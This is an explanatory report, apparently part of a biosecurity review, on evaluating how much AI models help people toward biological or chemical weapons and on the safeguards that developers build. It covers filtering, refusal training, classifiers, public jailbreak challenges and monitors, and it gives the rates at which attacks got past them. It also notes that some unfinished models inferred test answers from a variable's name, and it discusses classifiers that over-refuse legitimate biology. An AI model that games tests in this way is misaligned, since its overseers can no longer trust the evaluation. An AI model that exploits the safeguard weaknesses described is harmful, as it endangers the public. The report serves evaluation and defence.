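The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought some of the chats could help skilled biologists refine an attack. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in Manhattan, was much more sceptical about amateurs. He compared a virus to a Swiss watch and asked whether a do-it-yourself enthusiast could take one apart and put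 it back together. But Palacios also worried about experienced people using AI, so he and Kuhn may not disagree by much.

The companies disputed how dangerous the transcripts were. OpenAI said that one of Esvelt's examples did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Google said that its biologists had found the information in his Gemini chats to be public and harmless, and that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was "an enormous difference" between text that sounds plausible and what a person would need in order to act. Each company has an interest in giving this answer, and the newspaper has an interest too because it is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.

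Qualified people thus read the same text and reached opposite conclusions, and no safe experiment could show who was right. Readers can't judge either, because the newspaper sensibly withheld the details. The sample is also skewed, because the scientists shared conversations that had worried them, and nobody knows how many dull or useless ones they left out. A novice might also have got less help than these experts did, although Relman's remark about unasked questions suggests the gap may be smaller than it seems.

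Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) accept in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that expert testing of this kind can prove that a dangerous ability exists. But they argue that it can't establish whether a model systematically helps non-experts, because it doesn't compare non-experts who have the model with similar people who don't.

### Trials with novices on paper

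The earliest studies were small and tested weak models. In a 2023 classroom exercise, students without scientific training got dual-use information from chatbots, but the study had no comparison group. RAND, a research institute, then assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a model. According to Gupta and colleagues, the two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least that large 64% of the time. RAND's models dated from the summer of 2023, and 15 teams are too few to detect anything but a very large effect. OpenAI ran a bigger trial of GPT-4 in early 2024, with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates. Participants with the model did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

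By 2025 the results of written tests had changed. Novices wrote better plans with Claude, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply the ASL-3 protections. A much broader study followed from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave biology novices difficult problems from eight sets of test questions. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English or philosophy answered many questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 with technical backgrounds worked on longer computing tasks, mostly one each, either with models or with only the internet. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The models were ones available in mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

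The novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. Zhang and colleagues report an overall odds ratio of 4.16, which they summarise as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 2.63 to 6.87. Without a model, novices were right about 5% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18%. Accuracy therefore rose roughly three and a half times, but novices with models still got more than four in five questions wrong.

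On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, ahead of the experts' 22.2%. They also beat the experts on two of the other three sets for which expert scores existed. But the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the two groups did not work under equal conditions. The models alone often beat the novices who were using them. The novices evidently missed some of the models' knowledge, either by asking poor questions or by overruling correct answers. They were also overconfident. When participants with models were completely sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without models.

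On the eighth set, both groups received the most important published paper on the problem. Novices without models scored 58% and those with models scored 53%, a difference small enough to be chance. This suggests that the measured benefit of a model depends a good deal on what other material people have.

Developers compare their models with different baselines. Reflection released its Beam model in November, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Most studies use the internet alone as the baseline, but Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. This comparison shows what Beam adds to the help already available from Kimi K3. It can't show how far both models have raised the danger since 2023, the problem that Anthropic's fixed baseline was meant to solve. The result was not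 statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

### Trials in a real laboratory

A person can know what to do in a laboratory and still lack the practice to do it. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether a model helps with this practical skill. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, they recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and gave them a common, harmless task that takes about three days. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT with o1, a reasoning model from 2024. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four of those with the model had finished, compared with three of those without it.

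A difference of one person is too small to prove anything, and Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. The study was more useful for showing how advice fails. While preparing it, the team tried an earlier version of ChatGPT, which kept telling volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The model used in the final study didn't make this mistake, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

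The research organisation Active Site ran a far larger trial in Massachusetts between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks. The tasks were safe, but together they resembled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use models as well. The models were the best then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the extra filters that companies add. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

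The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people with models did (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%), so the models made no detectable difference. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, those with models came to see them as less useful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

Other measures from the same trial are more favourable to the models. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. But the team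 chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

The study by Zhang and colleagues found that models greatly helped inexperienced people, while the Active Site trial found little or no benefit with many of the same models and similarly inexperienced people. The results probably differ because participants in the Zhang study had to give answers, while those in the Active Site trial had to produce physical results. A developer who had seen only the Zhang study would have greatly overestimated how much those models helped a beginner in a laboratory.

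### Why a null result does not clear later models

A trial can miss an effect if too few participants succeed. Before the Active Site trial began, its designers assumed that about 19% of participants would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 40% with models. Few participants in either group succeeded. Five did so with the internet alone, and about 13 would have had to succeed with models for the difference to be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if models had tripled them.

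"No significant difference" means that a huge benefit is unlikely, though a moderate one is still quite possible. The study leaves more room for concern than the figures of 5.2% and 6.6% alone suggest, but it is still the best evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists.

Those models are now about a year and a half old. Companies have since improved both the models and the software around them, and people have had more practice using them. Participants in the trial got only four hours of training with AI, and two in five of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work to ask what was wrong. A patient attacker might use the same model better. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, since participants did not have to equip a laboratory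 or obtain materials, as a real novice working alone would.

The trial was also confined to novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that the benefit may depend on what users already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Someone with years of laboratory practice in another branch of biology already has the practical skills that the students lacked, and mainly needs the knowledge that models are good at providing. No trial of comparable size has tested such people. There are fewer of them than novices, but Kuhn and Palacios both worried about more skilled users.

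Forecasters had expected more from the models. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a survey of biology experts and people with strong forecasting records. As a group, they predicted that novices would have success rates of 12% with the internet and 27% with models, overestimating both the novices and the AI. They also estimated that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They presumably expected the risk to rise much less than the benefit because an attacker faces many other obstacles. After they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, their risk estimates moved much closer together, though they may not have become more accurate.

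### GPT-6 Astra and the newest evaluations

Developers have to decide about each new model before anyone can run a trial as long as Active Site's, so they use knowledge tests instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) shows how much interpretation these tests require. OpenAI used four of them to decide whether Astra should count as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. Each test had a mark based on how well experts do, and Astra exceeded it on three of the four, including the virology test, where it scored 55.78% against a mark of 31%.

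One of the three passes depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. Astra answered 63% of the questions on that test correctly, well below the 80% mark, but it declined many others. OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90% and would give a model that refused every question 100%. The rule is deliberately cautious, because safety training may have stopped the model from saying what it knows.

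SecureBio also tested Astra and reported 57.8% on the virology test, leaving refused questions out of the calculation. OpenAI's published figures imply that Astra refused about 7% of the virology questions, so the same method would have given OpenAI roughly 60%. A gap of two or three points means little, because the organisations ran the test separately and may have used different versions of the model. A reader who compared SecureBio's 57.8% with OpenAI's refusal-adjusted 63.11% might wrongly conclude that one of them had found a more dangerous model.

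OpenAI adds that two of the three tests Astra passed may be "saturated", meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them, and it may retire both. That would leave one test that Astra passed and one that it failed, scoring 41% against a mark of 54%. OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High, though further laboratory trials might change its mind. This is a sensible decision based on weak evidence, and the company is fairly open about how weak the evidence is.

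The evidence is even weaker for chemistry. OpenAI focuses on biology because biological threats can be more severe, and it uses the biology results as indicators for the whole chemical and biological category. Astra's rating is therefore weak evidence of how much the model could help someone make a poison.

For the Critical level, which concerns experts and novel threats, OpenAI introduced three new tests and kept one old one. All four ask a model to predict the results of biological experiments, and Astra scored below the threshold on each. But OpenAI set these thresholds partly by surveying outside experts and says that choosing them is difficult. It also retired an older test after finding that some unfinished versions of the model had inferred from a carelessly named variable that only one answer in each set was correct. Astra itself scored zero on that test. A model can therefore find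 a clue to the answers without having the ability that a test is meant to measure.

Newer models do not improve on every measure. Astra had the highest virology score SecureBio had recorded, but on a test of rare specialist knowledge it scored 61.6%, below the 67.6% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the earlier model had already scored higher than any human expert on each of its knowledge tests. Above that level, a difference of a few points is weak evidence of a difference in danger. SecureBio's biologists also worked with a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that had no safeguards, and found that it gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks but still needed human judgement. The novice trials leave out such expert users, but a few employees' impressions are much weaker evidence than a trial.

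Anthropic has the same difficulty at its own upper threshold. MCNAIR, in its review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, urged the company to run larger exercises with people, develop new tests with outside organisations and commission independent assessments of the risk. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for that threshold in May 2026, two models earlier.

Outsiders can check a developer's reasoning only if the developer publishes enough detail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and proposed STREAM, a standard for what a company should disclose about its chemical and biological tests. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) then compared STREAM with three of the most detailed reports available, all from spring 2025. According to Gupta and colleagues, no report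 has fully met the standard.

### Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

Company thresholds use words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", so somebody has to decide before a trial which numerical results would meet them. Otherwise, a company could choose a definition that suits it after seeing the results. In 2026, Gupta and colleagues, of Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights, proposed a rule for this and tried it on an unreleased model.

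One study recruited 527 people with little or no relevant training and asked them to plan for fictional scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One group had only a search engine, a second had the model being tested from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second. This design separated help with writing a plan from help with improving one. Sixty-seven specialists scored the plans for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and chance of success, without knowing who had used the model.

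To count as "material uplift", the difference between the groups must be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale. The researchers tightened the standard for significance because they were comparing many scores at once and some would differ by luck. Suppose that reviewers gave plans an average 20% chance of success without the model. A rise to 28% would not count, however certain it was, because it is only eight points. A rise to 35% would count only if it was unlikely to be due to luck. At least one score has to meet both requirements for new plans and for revised ones.

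Only radiological weapons met this criterion, although reviewers rated 19% to 69% of the model's instructions as equal to an expert's, depending on which of the four domains they covered. A model can evidently give expert-quality answers without measurably helping people, which supports Sanderford's reply to the newspaper more than Relman's alarm, at least for beginners with two days at most. Amazon then retrained the model, updated its filters and repeated the test, and the model no longer met the criterion.

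The ten-point requirement suits common outcomes better than rare ones. For the biological plans that people wrote or revised with the model, the lowest of the reviewers' average estimates put the chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, so a ten-point rise on that measure was impossible even if the plans written without the model had no chance of causing them. A model that raised the chance from 0.5% to 2.5% would have made mass casualties five times as likely, yet the increase would have been eight points too small to meet the requirement. Other scores, such as technical accuracy, had more room to rise and could have triggered the rule. A designer who borrows the rule should probably add a limit on relative increases for the worst outcomes.

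The rule also puts the burden of proof on those who think a model is dangerous, because a small or noisy trial will usually show no effect. OpenAI reversed that burden with Astra, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, and strengthened protections because it could not rule out the danger. That is the better default for irreversible harms, though it means restricting some models that would have been harmless.

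A developer can use a trial to clear a model if it looks at the top of the range of plausible effects, not only at whether the result was significant. It would first decide how large a benefit to attackers it could accept, then clear the model only if the data ruled out anything larger. The Active Site trial could not rule out a benefit of up to 2.62 times on a typical task, so a company that considered a doubling unacceptable could not have used the trial to clear even the models of mid-2025.

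## Building the safeguards and testing that they hold

If a developer cannot rule out that a model would give dangerous help, it may still release the model with safeguards, but it then has to show that they work. Developers usually combine several safeguards. They can remove hazardous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, run separate classifiers on requests and answers, and review suspicious conversations afterwards. Each safeguard misses something, and each costs money or makes the model less useful to people with good reasons to ask.

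### Removing hazardous material from training data

The earliest safeguard is to delete dangerous documents from a language model's training text before training starts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, lists methods ranging from keyword searches to classifiers that recognise hazardous passages by subtler patterns. If the deletion works, the model can't supply the information even to a user who gets past every refusal.

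However, deletion affects all users alike. The papers on pathogens that might help an attacker also teach a model to help with vaccines, and a company would have to train another model to restore that knowledge for a scientist it has checked. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model may combine harmless texts to work out some of what its developer removed. A model that can search the web may also find the missing information there.

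Filtering training data probably suits some hazard categories better than others. Practical instructions for making a toxin appear in relatively few documents, most of which have little other use. Knowledge about airborne particles is used across medicine, engineering and climate science, so a developer would struggle to remove it without worsening the model's answers about ventilation and inhalers.

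Some researchers try to remove knowledge after training, a method called unlearning. It is cheaper than training a new model, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that people may be able to reverse it with modest effort. A more drastic proposal is to teach the model plausible but wrong instructions. This might foil an attacker, but it might also mislead a legitimate researcher and make the model less reliable in ways that are hard to predict.

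### Training the model to refuse

Once a model has learned from text, its developer trains it further on examples of how to behave. Some examples pair harmful requests with suitable refusals, and others pair innocent requests that look alarming with helpful answers. The developer then rewards responses that follow its policy. This training adds almost nothing to the cost of a conversation, because no second model has to read it.

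It is hard to train a model to refuse harmful requests without also making it refuse harmless ones. Reflection measured this trade-off while training its Beam model. When it rewarded a version of the model for safe behaviour, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, but helpful answers to harmless requests fell by 10.5%. Reflection later merged this version with one trained for ability, which reversed about half of the gain in refusals and nearly all of the loss in helpful answers. After both stages, the model refused about 3.5% more harmful requests than at the start and answered about 1.6% fewer harmless ones.

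With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe completions, a form of training meant to give the model an option between refusing and fully complying. The training is based on whether the answer is safe, not on a guess about the user's intent. OpenAI reports that this improved safety, especially on dual-use questions. It should also help honest users, who get a general answer without the practical detail where they might otherwise have been refused.

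Refusal training changes how a model behaves but leaves its knowledge in place, so a jailbreak can still extract it. Before releasing ChatGPT agent in July 2025, OpenAI tested the model's training without its other safeguards, using difficult prompts from experienced testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. The model responded safely to 87.9% of them, compared with 77.9% for an earlier model, o4-mini. Other safeguards had to stop the unsafe responses to the rest, roughly one in eight prompts.

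Outsiders have found similar weaknesses. In 2025 NBC News got several OpenAI models to give weapons instructions they should have withheld. Cisco's security researchers reported that open-weight models from several developers also had weak defences against jailbreaks.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, even without the classifiers normally used with it. In one set of tests, half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training, so Astra could not have passed merely by memorising that attacker's methods.

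Another of OpenAI's tests lets an attacker adapt over several turns and try repeatedly, and the model passes only if it stays safe every time. This standard is demanding, because a model that resisted 99% of independent attempts would have only a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row. It is also the right standard for a persistent attacker, who needs to succeed only once.

### Turning written rules into a classifier

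A classifier runs alongside the main model and can block a request or an answer even when the model's own training fails. Training the classifier requires many examples of what to block, more than a developer can collect from real users. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a way to produce them from written rules.

The rules are Anthropic's constitution, which in its simplest example allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude writes many artificial requests and answers for each kind of content. Software translates these into other languages and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, so the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in unfamiliar forms. Anthropic adds harmless questions from a contractor to reduce false alarms. It trains one classifier on requests and another on answers.

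If the company changes a rule, it can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model. But any mistake in the rules carries over to the examples. If the constitution omits a way of causing harm, the classifiers will be trained on few examples of it.

Anthropic tested the method on 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time when the classifiers protected it. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

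An earlier prototype had withstood a harder test by people. Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a prize of up to $15,000. None succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run, so the result is weak evidence of how well a version that a company could afford to offer the public would hold up.

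### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then invited the public to attack an improved version for a week. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automated grader judged each answer. Together, the participants held more than 300,000 conversations and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days.

By the end, 339 people had passed the first question and four had passed all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours and that they averaged 50. It judged that only one of them had a truly universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline.

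The jailbreaks also seem to have made the answers worse. The grader awarded points for details that the same model tended to give when it had no safeguards. Averaged over the eight questions, passing answers earned about 69% as many points as the unguarded model's. This probably exaggerates the damage, because participants moved on once they passed instead of seeking a fuller answer. On one question, their answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded model's.

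Some conditions made the challenge easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by trying it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in ordinary use it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and updated the system.

Other differences could make the result too reassuring. The classifiers Anthropic deployed that May were smaller than those in the challenge and had a stricter limit on false alarms, either of which could make them easier to defeat. They covered biology, while the challenge dealt with chemistry, and Anthropic had found that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others. Attackers in early 2025 also had little experience with this kind of defence.

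Four successes in 3,700 hours is a good result against the attacker in Anthropic's threat model, who needs help many times. For poisons, one answer may be enough, so the number of people who got at least one answer, 339, is more relevant.

### What Anthropic deployed with ASL-3

When Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the classifiers were one of several measures. Anthropic also ran slower and more powerful classifiers over past conversations, paid outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting universal jailbreaks, and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for such jailbreaks. It exempted some vetted customers from the filters. It also strengthened security against theft of the model, because a thief could run it without filters.

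Before release, Anthropic tested the classifiers on several sets of questions. The classifiers blocked every prompt or answer from the company's own trial of attack planning, but only 72.3% from the Virology Capabilities Test and 64.6% from another public set. Anthropic did not expect to block everything in the public sets, because their creators had left out the most hazardous questions. That expectation was reasonable, but the lower figures are very hard to judge, because the unblocked questions may include both harmless ones and ones the classifiers should have caught.

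Anthropic also planned for failures. When someone reports a jailbreak, a language model writes many variations on it, and the company trains a new classifier on them. In a test on old attack prompts, training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days.

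The fix raised the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Both figures are far above the 0.38 points that Anthropic measured across all its users, most of whom never ask about advanced biology. A safeguard can therefore have a low average refusal rate and still refuse biologists often, so anyone judging it should ask for both rates.

Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to exist on at most one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. The company considered this acceptable because an attacker working for weeks or months would keep losing access, and because most jailbreaks make the model's answers worse.

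### What the newer classifiers changed

Further testing showed a weakness in the original design. One classifier read requests and another read answers, so neither could recognise harm that was apparent only when the two were read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Anthropic replaced them with a single "exchange" classifier, which reads each answer as the model writes it, along with the conversation that led to it.

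This made the system harder to defeat but increased the computing needed to run it by about 50%. To reduce that, the team split the work into two stages. A classifier that needs little computing reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because they only trigger a second check and don't block the user. In the first version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

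The team then replaced the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, which needs even less computation because it uses internal numbers the model already produces as it processes each word or part of a word. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned from examples, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. During training, the team averaged the totals over several successive pieces of text so that a single odd word would not cause a whole answer to be flagged. In the final system, the probe screens every exchange, and the probe and a larger classifier together judge the suspicious ones.

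Anthropic says the final system requires about 1% more computing, down from 23.7%. In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, probably mostly from people asking about biology and chemistry.

The team also paid people to attack each version. It counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

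| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The measured rates improve steadily, but the last one is based on a single success, so the true rate could be more than five times as high. That would make the final system no better than the original. The evidence that the final system is much cheaper and interrupts fewer people is stronger than the evidence that it is safer.

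Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours of testing, but such a result depends partly on who does the testing. Nobody in the paid programme found one for the two-stage version without a probe either, yet Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that expert attackers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Successful jailbreaks still tended to make the model's answers worse. On a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 49% and 32% under two kinds of jailbreak. The gap between the two jailbreak scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find other methods that reduce the model's performance less.

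### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI built a similar defence around ChatGPT agent, but divided the work differently. A fast classifier first checks only whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model assigns the response to a category, which determines whether the user may see it. The system checks the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and the final answer.

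The second model sorts content into three main categories. "Biological weaponization" covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. "High risk dual use biology" covers help that would make a real difference to someone designing, altering, growing or deploying a self-replicating agent, even for a vaccine. "Low risk dual use biology" covers general explanations that wouldn't directly enable anyone to do laboratory work. The monitor allows answers in the low-risk category and blocks the other two.

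In tests, the topic classifier caught 96% of biology content. About a quarter of what it passed on was not about biology, which used some extra computing but blocked nobody. The tests of the second model used deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. It caught 83.8% of the content it should have blocked, and about a third of the content it flagged should not have been flagged. OpenAI says it chose to catch more dangerous exchanges even though this meant blocking more safe ones.

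Dividing the work by topic saves money, but anything the topic classifier misses never reaches the more careful model. This could affect poisons in particular, because OpenAI's published description of the first stage mentions only biology, even though the company treated the agent as High in both biology and chemistry. The high-risk dual-use category covers biological agents that replicate themselves, and ricin does not. A request to make ricin might still count as weaponisation or break another rule, but the description does not make this clear. OpenAI's monitors may have changed since July 2025, so a reviewer should ask how the current ones handle toxins.

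Outside testers found faults before the release. The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, using confidential information such as the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI says it fixed all seven. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours and warned that the system's heavy reliance on its monitor could make the monitor a single point of failure. FAR.AI still considered the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

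OpenAI also asked people with scientific training outside biology to answer written questions about making two biological agents, with or without the AI agent's help. The average score on one set of questions was 50.5% with the AI agent and 44.7% without it, and on the other set 36.9% with it and 37.8% without. OpenAI had designed the trial to detect only a large benefit, and found none. But no group used the AI agent without its safeguards, so the trial cannot show whether the safeguards prevented a benefit or the AI agent would have helped these people little even without them.

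### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous requests are rare, so even with an accurate filter, most flagged conversations are innocent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have one million conversations with a chatbot about biology and ten are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others will flag nine or ten dangerous conversations and about 5,000 innocent ones, so about one flag in 530 is correct. If the company blocks everything the filter flags, about 5,000 people lose an answer they should have had. If employees instead spend five minutes checking each flagged conversation, the checks will take more than 400 hours.

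A second stage could check only the flagged conversations. If it flagged 95% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the innocent ones, the 5,000 false alarms would shrink to 100, and about nine of the ten dangerous conversations would remain. One alarm in twelve would then be real, and employees could check them all in about nine hours. But a dangerous conversation would have to trigger both stages, so the system would miss about 10% of them, twice as many as before.

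A developer can catch some of these by making the first stage more sensitive. Suppose it now catches 99% of the dangerous conversations but also passes on 10% of the innocent ones. The second stage then receives about 100,000 innocent conversations, and if it wrongly flags 2% of them, it blocks 2,000 people. To keep that number at 100, it could wrongly flag only 0.1%. A more sensitive first stage therefore works well only if the second stage is very accurate.

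Real systems will probably do worse than this arithmetic, which assumes that the second stage is as accurate on flagged conversations as on any others. Innocent conversations that trigger the first stage tend to resemble dangerous ones, so the second stage is likely to misjudge them more often.

The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's test, in which about two-thirds of the second model's flags were correct. OpenAI built that test from difficult and often dangerous examples. Dangerous conversations are much rarer in ordinary traffic, so a far larger share of the flags there would be false.

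### Reviewing flagged use afterwards

A classifier has to work while the user waits, but a company can examine conversations later with slower, more capable tools. Later review can also reveal a pattern across conversations that each look harmless. The Frontier Model Forum points out that suspicious patterns are hard to define without invading users' privacy or flagging ordinary research, since a doctoral student may ask about the same virus every day for months.

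OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, to find ChatGPT agent users who may be trying to create a biological threat. It tested the process by running it on two days of conversations from its own authorised attackers. Every tester active in that period entered the queue for human review, and the reviewers banned their accounts. This shows that the process can catch people who attack the system persistently, but it is weaker evidence that it would catch a user who asks one clear question and leaves.

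Review helps most against attacks that take weeks or months of repeated use, because reviewers have time to intervene. A company that relies on review to deal with rare failures should therefore set a stricter standard for its immediate filters on toxins.

Review can also change how a model treats someone from then on. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users whom its systems have flagged as potentially high risk. This spares most biologists the stricter rules, but a scientist flagged by mistake gets a less useful model. The Frontier Model Forum lists a harsher, still experimental option of slowing down or degrading the answers persistent misusers get, without telling them. A scientist flagged by mistake might then trust a wrong answer.

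### Open-weight models

Most of these layers depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The only safeguards included in that copy are those built in through the choice of training data and the training itself. The person running it can leave out the classifiers, and no company reviews the conversations. The Frontier Model Forum notes that further training can also undo refusals, because the underlying knowledge remains in the model. Data filtering is therefore more important for open-weight models than for others.

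Businesses that offer an open-weight model to the public can add a classifier, but the free ones perform poorly on biology. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, a blog post from a company that makes software for biologists, describes a test of six free classifiers on 33 disguised dangerous tasks and 40 legitimate ones. Llama Guard 4 caught the most dangerous tasks, 76%, but also blocked 55% of the legitimate ones. Nemotron caught only 9% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 12% of the legitimate ones.

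Many of the classifiers seemed to react to alarming names. Five of the six blocked a request about a project to control malaria, and four blocked one about a diagnostic test for Ebola. The evaluation was small and covered only classifiers that read requests, and most of them were not designed specifically for biology. LatchBio also reports that commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tended to refuse routine scientific requests more often than ones with a hidden danger, so the problem isn't confined to free software.

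Beam, an open-weight model that Reflection released in November 2026, relies mainly on refusal training to withhold dangerous biological information. Reflection removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content from the training data, but left filters for individual kinds of harm to later models. Beam refused 64.6% of a set of 398 high-risk biology requests, the second-highest rate among 13 open-weight models. The leader, Muse Glimmer, refused 77.1%, and ten of the others refused fewer than 36%. Beam also answered 97.2% of harmless biology questions, so it rarely turned away legitimate users. These tests covered only the model as released, and a copy could respond differently if its new owner had trained the refusals away.

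Reflection defends releasing Beam mainly by its *marginal risk*, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already download. If an attacker can get equally useful help from an existing open-weight model, withholding Beam protects nobody. Withholding it would also deprive researchers of a model they could inspect and test for weaknesses, and leave the benefits of AI with fewer people. Reflection concluded that Beam did not materially increase the risk from biological or chemical weapons compared with similar models.

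The evidence for biology is mixed. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of the 13 models, though four others were within one percentage point. It ranked lower on most of the other biology tests. In the small trial that compared Beam with Kimi K3, 17 of the 20 novices scored zero. Kimi K3 users averaged 6.6 points and Beam users 0.4, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices. That conclusion is too strong for such a small trial, and safeguard designers should worry about even one unusually successful user.

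The marginal-risk argument is hard to answer for any one release, but small increases in risk can add up across releases. If every developer treated a lead of two percentage points on a test of dangerous knowledge as immaterial, ten releases could raise the best available score by 20 points. Anthropic's fixed 2023 baseline avoids this problem. However, nearly every modern model would look dangerous against a fixed baseline, so a developer could reasonably compare a new model with both the baseline and existing models, and report both results.

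A model that only matches an existing one on knowledge can still add risk. Reflection says that Beam needs three to four times less computing power to run than many models of its class, which could put similar knowledge within reach of more people. Nearly all of them would benefit, but a risk assessment should still account for the wider access.

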